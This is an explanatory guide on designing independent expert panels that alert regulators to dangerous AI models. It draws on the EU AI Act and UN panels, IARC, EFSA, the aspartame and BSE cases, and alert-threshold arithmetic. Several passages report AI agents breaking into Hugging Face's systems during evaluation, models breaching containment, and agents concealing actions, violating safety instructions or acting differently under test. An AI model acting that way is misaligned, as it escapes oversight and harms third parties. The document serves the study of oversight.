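# How to design independent expert panels that can credibly flag dangerous AI models

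## Expert panels, alerts and what makes them credible

An expert panel on product safety is a group of scientists whom a public body asks to judge whether something people use, or soon will, could do serious harm. Such panels have assessed food additives, pesticides, medicines and suspected causes of cancer for decades. In 2026 two new ones began work on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. An alert is a panel's formal statement that a product may be dangerous and needs attention. Alerts have no force of their own, so they matter only if regulators, governments or the public believe them enough to act. Much of a panel's design is therefore meant to give outsiders good reason to believe its alerts.

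Unlike a panel, which can only give reasons, a regulator can compel companies to act. In the EU, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It can demand documents from a company, evaluate its models and request changes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

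Evaluators, the equivalent of testing laboratories for AI models, are organisations outside the company that test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report from an AI Office workshop, covers what should qualify an evaluator and what makes it independent. A panel considers evaluators' results alongside other evidence and decides what they mean. One person can do both jobs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission may appoint members of its AI panel to evaluate models on its behalf, but it must check whether that work would compromise a task the member already has on the panel.

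Members of a stakeholder forum represent interests, while members of an expert panel sit in a personal capacity and answer for their own judgement. The AI Act also has a stakeholder forum, the Advisory Forum, with members from industry, civil society and academia. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones.

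### Four bodies

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classifies suspected causes of cancer by the strength of the evidence that they cause it. Its Monographs programme has reviewed chemicals, occupations, infections and habits since 1971. For each review, IARC appoints a new working group, usually of 15 to 30 scientists, who meet in Lyon for about a week and place each agent in one of four classes, from "carcinogenic to humans" down to "not classifiable". They judge hazard, the capacity to cause harm under some conditions, and leave others to estimate the size of the risk in daily life. IARC makes its classifications public. Health ministries, regulators, courts and newspapers use them, but IARC cannot require any of these users to act.

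The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises on risks in food and animal feed but does not approve or ban anything itself. The EU founded it in 2002, after the crisis over BSE, a cattle disease that spread to people through infected beef. EFSA works through ten standing panels of outside scientists, each with up to about twenty members, and a Scientific Committee that coordinates them. Scientists apply through open calls, and EFSA's Management Board appoints the members. Their opinions go mainly to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states.

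The AI Act's Scientific Panel (the EU panel) has 60 members, the most that its rules allow. The Commission selects them and announced their appointment for two-year terms in a press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026). At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of the associated countries of the European Economic Area. According to the Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 are, and most members work in academia. The panel advises the AI Office on which models carry systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) and on how to test them. It also helps national authorities that ask for support. Its most formal instrument is the qualified alert under Article 90 of the Act, a reasoned warning to the AI Office that a majority of all members must vote for.

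Since a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the EU panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the session on 23 November, describes those questions, briefings on enforcement and the planning of future work, but mentions no qualified alert.

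The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. The UN Secretary-General recommended the candidates and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the panel's *FAQ*. The *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* gives their term as three years. The panel covers only non-military AI. It presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states, and can publish briefs on any issue of concern, but it may not set rules or prescribe policy.

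*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, shows how that panel warns. The brief concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep more capable agents under control. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable. The panel addressed its warning to every government, and no authority had a duty to answer it. A qualified alert from the EU panel, by contrast, would go to a single office with legal powers over the company concerned.

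### Models, providers and the 10^25 line

The AI Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, determine what the EU panel can raise an alert about. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many other systems. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before any release. The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges.

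The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary speech does. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that others build on the model. The European Commission describes it more simply as large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact, so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

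Capability is hard to measure directly, so the law also considers how much computation went into training a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about twelve days.

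Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that a model has been found dangerous, but it does give the provider duties such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft or attack. A model below the threshold can also come under these duties if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as the size of its training data and the number of its registered users. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, so the panel's judgement can make up for what a count of operations misses. Article 51 also requires the Commission to adjust the computing threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

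The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or that a model meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. An alert about classification may be correct even if the model has never harmed anyone, so reading it as a finding of danger would be a mistake.

### Three tests of credibility

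*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) gives the usual account of why decision-makers heed some expert advice and ignore the rest. Drawing on studies of environmental policy, it proposes three tests. Advice is salient if it is relevant to a decision that someone faces, credible if its evidence and arguments are technically sound, and legitimate if those affected see the process as unbiased and respectful of opposing views and interests. The paper uses "credible" narrowly. In everyday speech, and in most disputes over panels, a "credible" panel is one that passes all three tests.

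Suppose ten specialists examine whether a model can help a beginner write malicious software. They use good methods and correctly conclude within a month that it can, but all ten have consulting contracts with the provider's main rival. The provider can easily point to those contracts in reply, and a regulator who relied on the panel would have to defend its membership before discussing its findings. Now suppose the job goes to ten people with no ties to anyone, who hold open hearings, hear the provider out and report after fourteen months. Nobody could fault their process, but the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time they report.

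The United States and Ukraine both questioned the UN panel's fairness when its members were appointed. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer reported, and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies open to influence by authoritarian regimes. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated. Neither complaint concerned the quality of the panel's science, since it had not yet published any. Fairness in this sense depends partly on how the audience sees the panel, and a panel that speaks to 193 states has many audiences to satisfy.

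Cash and colleagues also warned that doing better on one of the tests can mean doing worse on another. Members from industry may know things that no outsider does, which makes a panel's findings sounder but the panel seem less fair. Long consultation makes the process seem fairer but the findings less relevant. A designer can seldom fully satisfy all three tests and has to decide where to compromise.

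### Independence from industry, from governments, and impartiality of mind

"Independent" is the word that both AI panels use of their members, and it covers several different things.

Independence from industry concerns money and employment. Members of the EU panel may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI instead requires members to declare their financial, professional and personal interests, but lets them keep their jobs. Its *Panel Members* lists staff of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The UN nonetheless describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". This fairly describes the capacity in which they serve, but it is plainly wrong about who pays some of their salaries, and critics of the panel will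 easily discover this.

A panel's independence from governments depends on who appoints it, who hosts it and who can give it orders. The EU panel is more exposed to government influence than to industry influence. The Commission selects its members, appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation, and names the members who lead individual tasks and draft the results (the rapporteurs). The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run its secretariat, so the AI Office would receive alerts from a panel it helps to run. However, members may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" (*Article 68*, artificialintelligenceact.eu), and they may prepare a qualified alert without a request. The UN panel's secretariat also comes from its parent body, but it does not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings do not need UN approval.

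Impartiality of mind is a willingness to follow the evidence to an unwelcome conclusion. A company scientist can be fully impartial, while someone with no ties to any company or government may not be, for example after years of arguing in public that a class of models is harmless or catastrophic. Because outsiders can't observe bias directly, panels regulate visible ties as a proxy for it. The EU rules seem to reflect this limit, since members are asked to declare any interest that others may "reasonably" perceive as compromising, as well as any that actually is.

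Overlap between panels also matters. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the 40-member UN panel, also sits on the 60-member EU panel. One shared member is a small overlap, but if both panels warned about the same model, the second warning would be slightly weaker evidence than one from a wholly separate panel.

### Why AI models are a harder case than chemicals

Benzene has not changed since scientists first linked it to leukaemia, so a panel can spend years reviewing it and the findings will still apply. AI providers, however, replace or alter their models within months. IARC announces its reviews about a year ahead, which would be too slow for many AI models. The AI panels have moved faster than that, but still slowly. The Commission opened its call for experts in June 2025 and appointed them a year later. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in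 about two months after the event, and the EU panel held a special meeting on loss of control in October. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that governments need solid evidence to govern AI well but may get it too late to use it.

AI panels also depend on the companies they scrutinise for much of their evidence. IARC works largely from published studies, and any competent laboratory can buy a chemical and repeat an experiment on it. EFSA relies on studies that companies submit when they want a product approved, but standard test protocols govern much of that work. UNRIC's *AI explained* notes that many safety assessments of AI models come from the companies that develop them, and testing methods are still so new that helping to develop them is one of the EU panel's own tasks. The panel's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic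 illustrate this dependence. The AI Office had to ask the companies to list all instances in which their models had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since, because the companies held much of the basic record of what had gone wrong.

Finally, AI agents, unlike chemicals, can react to being tested. The UN panel warned in September that current training methods can lead AI agents to conceal their actions and knowingly violate safety instructions, and that such agents are getting better at finding loopholes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation at the time. A clean test result for a chemical can mislead because the dose was wrong or the study was too short, but a panel assessing an AI agent also has to consider whether the agent behaved differently because of the test.

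## Deciding what question the panel answers

A panel needs a question before it can weigh evidence, and many public disputes between panels begin because the panels answered different questions. One panel may find that a substance can cause cancer while another finds that ordinary use of it is safe. Both may be right, but newspapers will probably still report that the experts disagree.

### Hazard, risk and IARC's groups

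The preamble that sets the rules for IARC's Monographs (IARC, 2019) defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as an estimate of the probability that cancer will occur given some level of exposure to that hazard. Acid in a sealed tank is as hazardous as the same acid in an open bucket on a classroom floor, but it poses far less risk. IARC's working groups judge only the hazard. The agency blurred this distinction for decades in the title of the series, which referred to the evaluation of "carcinogenic risks" until IARC changed it in 2019 to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards".

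A working group rates three bodies of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies in laboratory animals, and mechanistic studies of whether the agent acts in the body as known carcinogens do. It then uses the combined ratings to place the agent in one of four groups.

| Group | IARC's wording | Usual basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people, or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong evidence of mechanism in exposed people |
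| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of mechanism. At least one must involve exposed people or human cells or tissues |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | Only one of those three |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Everything else |

None of this measures how much cancer an agent causes. An agent that causes one extra cancer in a million lifetimes belongs in Group 1 if the human studies are good enough, while a potent carcinogen that nobody has studied would go in Group 3. IARC warns that a Group 3 classification is not a finding of safety and often means that the research has large gaps.

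IARC says it names hazards even where the risk looks low because many people may be exposed at low levels, and because nobody has measured the exposure in many populations.

### Aspartame, July 2023

On 14 July 2023, IARC and JECFA both published findings on aspartame, the sweetener in many diet drinks. JECFA is the expert committee on food additives of the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. According to IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), IARC put aspartame in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans", on limited evidence of a link with one type of liver cancer. JECFA left the acceptable daily intake unchanged at up to 40 mg per kilogram of body weight.

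For a 70 kg adult, that limit is 40 × 70 = 2,800 mg a day. Assuming no aspartame from other food, the adult would reach it after a little over 9 cans of diet drink with 300 mg of aspartame each, or 14 cans with 200 mg each. A 20 kg child, for whom the hazard is the same, would reach the limit at 800 mg, or roughly three to four cans.

IARC and JECFA were closer on the evidence about aspartame than the headlines suggested. Food Safety Magazine's *JECFA Concludes Safety of 15 Food Flavorings, Aspartame* explains that JECFA identifies a hazard, characterises it, estimates how much people eat, and combines the results into a statement of risk. So JECFA looked at the cancer studies too, and found the association in humans "not convincing". In their joint release, the two bodies describe Group 2B as including agents with "limited, but not convincing" human evidence. IARC treated that evidence as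 grounds for a label and a call for research, while JECFA saw no reason to change the acceptable daily intake.

The reception was still muddled. Two inside sources gave IARC's verdict to Reuters before the official date, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Decades-Long Struggle to Figure Out Whether Aspartame Is Bad for You*, so the public heard about the hazard before JECFA had published its view of the risk. An opinion article in The Irish Times (2023) called the statements "seemingly conflicting" and said IARC's wording "creates confusion". Scientific American's *Aspartame Declared ‘Possible’ Carcinogen. Here’s What That Really Means* set out both findings, but its summary still used the phrase "a possible risk of liver cancer", which turns a hazard grade into a risk. Francesco Branca, WHO's nutrition director, told reporters that "we have, in a sense, raised a flag here" and said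 the problem was with heavy consumers, according to Michigan Public (2023). Mary Schubauer-Berigan of IARC said that people should not read the label as a statement of a "known cancer hazard", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *WHO warns of sweetener that may cause cancer; FDA disagrees*. A label works badly if officials have to explain what it doesn't mean on the day it is announced.

The FDA (2023), the American food and drug regulator, disputed that the studies supported even Group 2B. A clearer division of questions would not have removed this disagreement, because it was about the hazard evidence itself. Industry groups joined the dispute too. The sweetener industry's association (ISA) pointed out in its *Response to World Health Organization Reviews of Aspartame* that kimchi is also in Group 2B. Gizmodo's *Your Favorite TikTok Dietitian Might Be Paid Off by Big Food* relayed an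 investigation which found that a soda trade group had paid influencers to defend aspartame, and that they had not disclosed it.

Explaining the numbers may not be enough either. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in food safety on social media*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) coded 1,863 posts about aspartame on the Chinese platform Weibo. Only 23% came from health professionals or medical institutions. The most common kind of post discussed probabilities and safe limits, like the sum about cans, and drew fewer likes and reposts. These posts drew more when they also told readers what to do. Likes are a poor measure of understanding, but a warning can't inform many people if nobody shares it.

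### Is classification by hazard alone misleading?

The fullest case against it comes from Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*. One of the ten authors worked for the pesticide maker Syngenta and several others were consultants. The authors declared no specific funding for the paper.

Their argument begins in the 1970s, when regulators assumed that chemicals divide into carcinogens and non-carcinogens, and that the carcinogens would be few enough to eliminate. But at the very high doses given to laboratory rodents, about half of all chemicals raised the number of tumours. So did about 60% of the medicines tested, although regulators had judged them safe for patients. If so many substances cause cancer under some conditions, what matters is how much of each it takes, which a grade for strength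 of evidence leaves out. Substances can share a class even when their cancer-causing doses differ by a factor of ten million. IARC puts both processed meat and sulfur mustard gas in Group 1.

Boobis and colleagues' last premise is that the public takes a hazard class as a measure of danger, and that some laws do much the same. By their account, EU pesticide law, which has its own similar classification, bars products in the top two cancer categories from registration whatever a risk assessment might show. They conclude that hazard classes used alone cause needless scares and deprive society of useful products, and that assessors should always go on to consider dose and exposure.

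Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015) had defended the programme a year earlier in *IARC Monographs*. More than a hundred scientists signed the paper, many of whom had served on IARC working groups. They were answering other critics, who had called the groups biased and the epidemiology weak, but the paper contains the premises of a defence. Societies have to identify a cause of cancer before they can control it. Identifying it requires a full review of the published evidence by scientists without conflicts of interest, which they argue IARC provides. Predicting the size of the risk takes separate information on exposure and response. As evidence, they cite the working groups' record of placing fewer than one in five of nearly 1,000 agents in Groups 1 or 2A and more than half in Group 3, with no Group 1 classification ever reversed by a later group. On this argument, the monographs are a sound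 basis for others to act on.

That record is a fair answer to a charge of bias, although IARC picks agents that somebody already suspects, so nobody knows what share a neutral panel should find carcinogenic. It doesn't address the example of processed meat and mustard gas, because even an unbiased panel would put both in Group 1.

IARC staff replied to Boobis in 2017, and Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* summarises the exchange. Dana Loomis and colleagues wrote that the critics had confused the scientific evaluation of hazards with the political task of managing risk. They added that insisting on a full risk assessment before anyone acts is itself "a political stance, not a scientific one". Similarly, the campaign group ChemSec argues in Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard-based management of chemicals* that companies can delay a decision by calling for more data. Boobis and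 colleagues replied that IARC had encouraged regulators to skip the middle steps. They accepted that hazard classes might be somewhat useful for poorly tested chemicals, but not for well-studied ones that need regulatory approval, and they did not say who decides which group a chemical belongs to.

Both sides agree on what the groups mean. They disagree about whether a panel is responsible for predictable misreadings of its labels, and about what should happen while exposure is still unknown. The critics have the better case on labels, and the aspartame episode has since strengthened it. IARC has the better case on timing, because exposure data often come late. A newly released AI model also looks much more like a poorly tested chemical than a well-studied one. Even Boobis and colleagues see value in hazard findings as an early warning, provided they are quick, come before the fuller assessment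 and are openly provisional.

### Hazard and risk in an AI model

For AI, the distinction needs four parts. A dangerous ability is what a model can do for a determined person who has good tools and has got past its refusals, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. This is closest to a chemical's hazard. A tendency to misbehave is a model's disposition to do harmful things that nobody asked for. Chemicals have no real equivalent. A model with this tendency can cause harm without a hostile user, as happened when agents run by their own developer broke into Hugging Face.

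Safeguards include refusals, filters, monitoring and checks on who may open an account. They lower the risk without changing the model's underlying ability. Exposure depends on how the model is deployed: how many people use it, what it may do without approval, and which systems it can reach. If a provider publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), users can remove many of the safeguards, and the provider can no longer control exposure.

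An evaluator who tests a model with its refusals switched on measures ability and safeguards together, so a low score may mean that the model can't do the task or only that it declined. A provider can also alter a filter or open a service to the public in an afternoon, while abilities mostly change with new training or new tools. Even so, a hazard finding made at release is incomplete. *Recital 111* of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

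### The two grounds in Article 90(1)

The EU panel can send a qualified alert on either of two grounds, and they fall on different sides of this line.

Whether a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" is a question about risk, which the Act defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The panel therefore cannot answer it from the model's abilities alone. "Concrete" and "identifiable" seem to require a particular harm and a describable way it could happen, and "at Union level" seems to require a scale beyond one firm or town. This ground applies to any general-purpose model, including those far below the computing threshold.

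Whether a model meets the conditions of Article 51 is closer to a hazard question. Those conditions depend mainly on "high impact capabilities", which assessors evaluate with benchmarks and other technical tools. The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains this focus by stating that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". But this test is rougher than IARC's. An IARC working group needs evidence that an agent causes cancer or acts as carcinogens do, whereas a model can meet Article 51 because it matches the best models, even if no one has shown how it would hurt a person. The question is also not purely about hazard, because one of the criteria for designation, the number of registered users, measures exposure.

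A provider can contest the presumption triggered by 10^25 operations, but only by arguing from the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). On that account, good filters or a short customer list would not be enough.

The law uses the name "systemic risk" for a class of models based largely on ability, much as IARC had "risks" in the title of a series about hazards. An alert that was only about classification could easily lead to a headline saying that EU experts had found a systemic risk in a company's model. Article 90, in the European Commission's text, requires an alert to give the provider's contact point, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. It does not expressly require the panel to state the ground for the alert, but the panel should do so in the first line.

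### One model, both grounds

Heron is an invented model that its provider trained with 6 × 10^24 operations. In March the provider offers it in the EU to 300 vetted security firms. Evaluators switch off its refusals and find that it matches the best models at turning software flaws into working attacks.

Heron is below the threshold, so no presumption applies. The panel could still argue that Heron has high-impact capabilities, or that the Commission should designate it as equivalent. The provider could not rebut the capabilities argument by pointing to its 300 careful customers. It would do better to reply that excellence in one field does not put a model among the most advanced overall. The risk ground looks weak in March, because if one user in 100,000 would try to attack a hospital, the expected number of attackers among 300 users is 0.003.

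In June the provider opens Heron to two million people in the EU, and an evaluator gets past its refusals in 40 of 50 attempts. Under the same assumption, 20 of those people are would-be attackers, and about 16 of them would get working help. The panel can name the harm, the victims and the route, and the risk extends across the EU. Heron itself has not changed since March. In July the provider repairs the refusals so that only one attempt in 50 succeeds, and the expected number of attackers who get working help drops to 0.4. An alert on the risk ground would have been right in June but out of date by July, while the case for classification would hold throughout.

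The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that one in 100,000 users means harm. JECFA had a daily limit that it had reviewed three times, but the panel would be guessing at this share. If the true share were one in a million, the June figure would fall from 16 to 1.6, though attackers who try again after a refusal would push it back up. A panel that publishes such an estimate should include the range and the date.

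### What the charter has to settle

A panel's charter, which sets its task, has to say whether the panel judges hazard, risk or both. A hazard finding can come early, needs little information about customers and still holds if the provider changes a filter, but it can cause the same problems as the label "possibly carcinogenic". A risk finding is more useful to a regulator choosing a measure, but it depends on deployment data that the provider holds, and it goes out of date. For AI, the best arrangement is probably a quick hazard finding, marked as provisional, followed by a dated risk finding. The EU panel already has a ground for each and only has to keep them separate.

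If the panel judges only hazard or only risk, the charter should say who judges the other and when both will publish. In May 2017, IARC's Governing Council encouraged a standard procedure for communicating hazard and risk findings (IARC, 2018), and the joint release on aspartame followed six years later. Publishing together takes longer, and the hazard finding may leak while the panel waits.

The charter should also specify whether evaluators test a model with its safeguards off, which suits a hazard question, or as customers get it, which suits a risk question. Running both tests costs more, but it shows how much of the protection depends on filters that somebody might remove.

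The charter should have a separate rule on the wording of alerts. Two separate statements, one for the strength of the evidence and one for the size of the possible harm, would be harder to misread than a single scale, though a single scale is easier to remember, which is the best argument for IARC's groups. The Weibo study suggests that alerts should also include what readers should do. The charter should also state that the absence of an alert does not certify that a model is safe, because providers will otherwise claim that it does.

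The last choice is whether the panel may examine models before release. A hazard finding is most useful then, because nobody outside the company has been exposed yet. But early versions change, so a warning about a prototype may not apply to the released model. The EU panel has little room to do this, since the Act regulates only models that companies place on the EU market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

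## Setting how sure the panel must be before it alerts

Once a panel has settled its question, it has to decide how much evidence is enough for an alert. It can err by issuing an alert about a model that isn't dangerous (a false alarm) or by failing to issue one about a model that is (a miss). With the same evidence, a panel can make one of these errors less common only by making the other more common. Collecting more evidence can reduce both, but it takes time, and people keep using the model in the meantime.

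### Why the threshold is partly a value judgement

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) makes the classic argument that how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so the scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough. Rudner would demand far more evidence that a drug was free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

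Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the choice to whoever has to act. Jeffrey pointed out that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this argument and objected that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about that probability. Jeffrey thought this objection confused having a degree of belief with accepting a claim about that degree.

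Heather Douglas made the argument more practical in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make choices long before they reach a conclusion, and each choice can tilt the result towards false alarms or misses. In Douglas's main example, research on a group of toxic pollutants called dioxins, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Counting more of the borderline growths as tumours leads to more false alarms but fewer misses. An evaluator makes a similar choice when deciding whether a model that completed four of five steps in a cyberattack has "succeeded", so a probability based on such choices already reflects value judgements.

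The panel can still follow Jeffrey's advice in the text of an alert by giving a probability and its range. But that doesn't settle whether to send one. The EU panel must either send a qualified alert or stay silent, and silence also has consequences. It is better for officials to publish in advance how bad they consider a false alert compared with a missed danger, and for the panel to estimate only the probability. The panel wasn't elected to weigh a company's losses against the public's safety. And if officials make that judgment only after they know which model is at stake, its provider will lobby them.

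### The rule

Let p be the probability, on the panel's evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss. If the panel alerts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_f. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_m. Alerting is better when

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C_f + C_m) > C_f, and therefore

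p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Under the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A panel that waits for the proof a criminal court needs is therefore acting as if false alarms were much worse than misses.

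The formula assumes that a correct alert prevents all the harm. If it prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes C_f / (C_f + e × C_m). With C_f = 1 and C_m = 50, the threshold rises from 2% to 9% if an alert prevents only a fifth of the harm. A panel whose alerts prevent little harm therefore needs to be surer before it sends one, and it has more reason to find out why they aren't working.

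The rule also works poorly when a miss is judged to be far worse than a false alarm. If somebody judges it a million times worse, the panel should alert at a probability of one in a million, which might cover every advanced model on sale. The AI Office couldn't use those alerts to decide which models to investigate. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm has to include the fact that it keeps the Office's small evaluation unit from investigating another model and makes people less likely to believe later alerts.

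One ratio won't suit every subject either. According to the European Commission, the EU panel met in November and discussed the scope of its first work on cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Missing a model that helps someone make a pathogen could be far worse than missing one that writes slightly more persuasive advertising.

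### An alert that only opens an inquiry

The harm from a false alarm depends on what an alert leads to. The European Commission's *Recital 163* describes qualified alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". Under Article 90, the Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. The mildest of these is a request for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than the title suggests. A provider that receives an unwarranted request loses staff time and legal fees, and perhaps some reputation.

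At the severe end, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). It can also fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A mistaken withdrawal would hurt the provider and everyone who had built a product on the model. Suppose we score that harm at 25, the harm of a needless inquiry at 1 and the harm of a miss at 50. The threshold for withdrawal is then 25/75, or 33%, compared with 2% for an inquiry.

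Similarly, the Act lets the panel send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a risk, but the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 applies that test to risk-reducing measures but not to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission will probably apply the higher test to both, because it would struggle to defend withdrawing a model on weaker grounds than it needs to request a new safeguard.

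A panel should take into account the harm its alerts can do, though. If news of one leaks, the provider may lose customers before the inquiry has begun. The European Commission seems to have considered this risk when it required a majority of members to back an alert, citing the "possible implications" for the provider.

### Two dangerous models in a hundred

Suppose evaluators test 100 models, of which two are dangerous. The test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 dangerous models and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 safe ones, so only about 27% of its flags (1.8 of 6.7) will be right. Safe models are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

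The 27% figure is high enough to justify an inquiry, which has a threshold of 2%, but not withdrawal, which has a threshold of 33%. The table uses the same costs to compare five policies for the whole group.

| Policy | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Open an inquiry into every model | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Open an inquiry into each flagged model | 4.9 | 10 | 14.9 |
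| Withdraw each flagged model at once | 122.5 | 10 | 132.5 |
| Retest each flagged model and withdraw it if the second test agrees | 11 | 19 | 30 |

The losses from the two middle policies that rely on an inquiry look small partly because they are calculated as if an inquiry always finds the truth. Under the last policy, the inquiry is a second test that has the same error rates. About 87% of the models that fail both tests are dangerous, well above the 33% needed. Withdrawing models on a single flag leads to greater losses than doing nothing.

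The 87% figure assumes that the second test's mistakes are independent of the first's. If a second evaluator uses the same questions and tools, it will probably flag the same safe models again, and the retest will add little. The base rate of two dangerous models in a hundred is also a guess. If it were ten in a hundred, 67% of the first flags would be right. A panel should publish its estimate of the base rate and warn people at the outset that most of its early alerts may be false alarms. Otherwise, when three out of four prove wrong, people will think the panel is failing even if it is working as designed.

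### A miss: BSE in Britain

In April 1988 British ministers asked a working party under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise on BSE, then a new disease in cattle. Its members reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health. They based this partly on scrapie, a related disease that British sheep had carried for over 200 years with no evidence that people had caught it. They added that if they had misjudged this likelihood, the implications would be "extremely serious".

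The caveat began to weaken on the day the report came out. Baroness Trumpington, a junior agriculture minister, passed on the warning in a written answer to the House of Lords (published in Hansard, the British parliamentary record), but "extremely serious" became "serious". She first described the risk as one that "appears remote" and, a few paragraphs later, as "very remote".

The BSE Inquiry, chaired by Lord Phillips, found that for ten years the government told people that there was no evidence that humans could catch BSE, that it was most unlikely to pose any risk to them, and that beef was safe to eat. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, announced that ten young people had contracted a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the probable cause. By September 2000 there had been more than 80 cases. Officials had believed the risk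 was remote and were anxious to prevent a panic, and the inquiry did not conclude that ministers had lied. But officials came to treat the working party's provisional opinion as settled science and lost sight of its warning.

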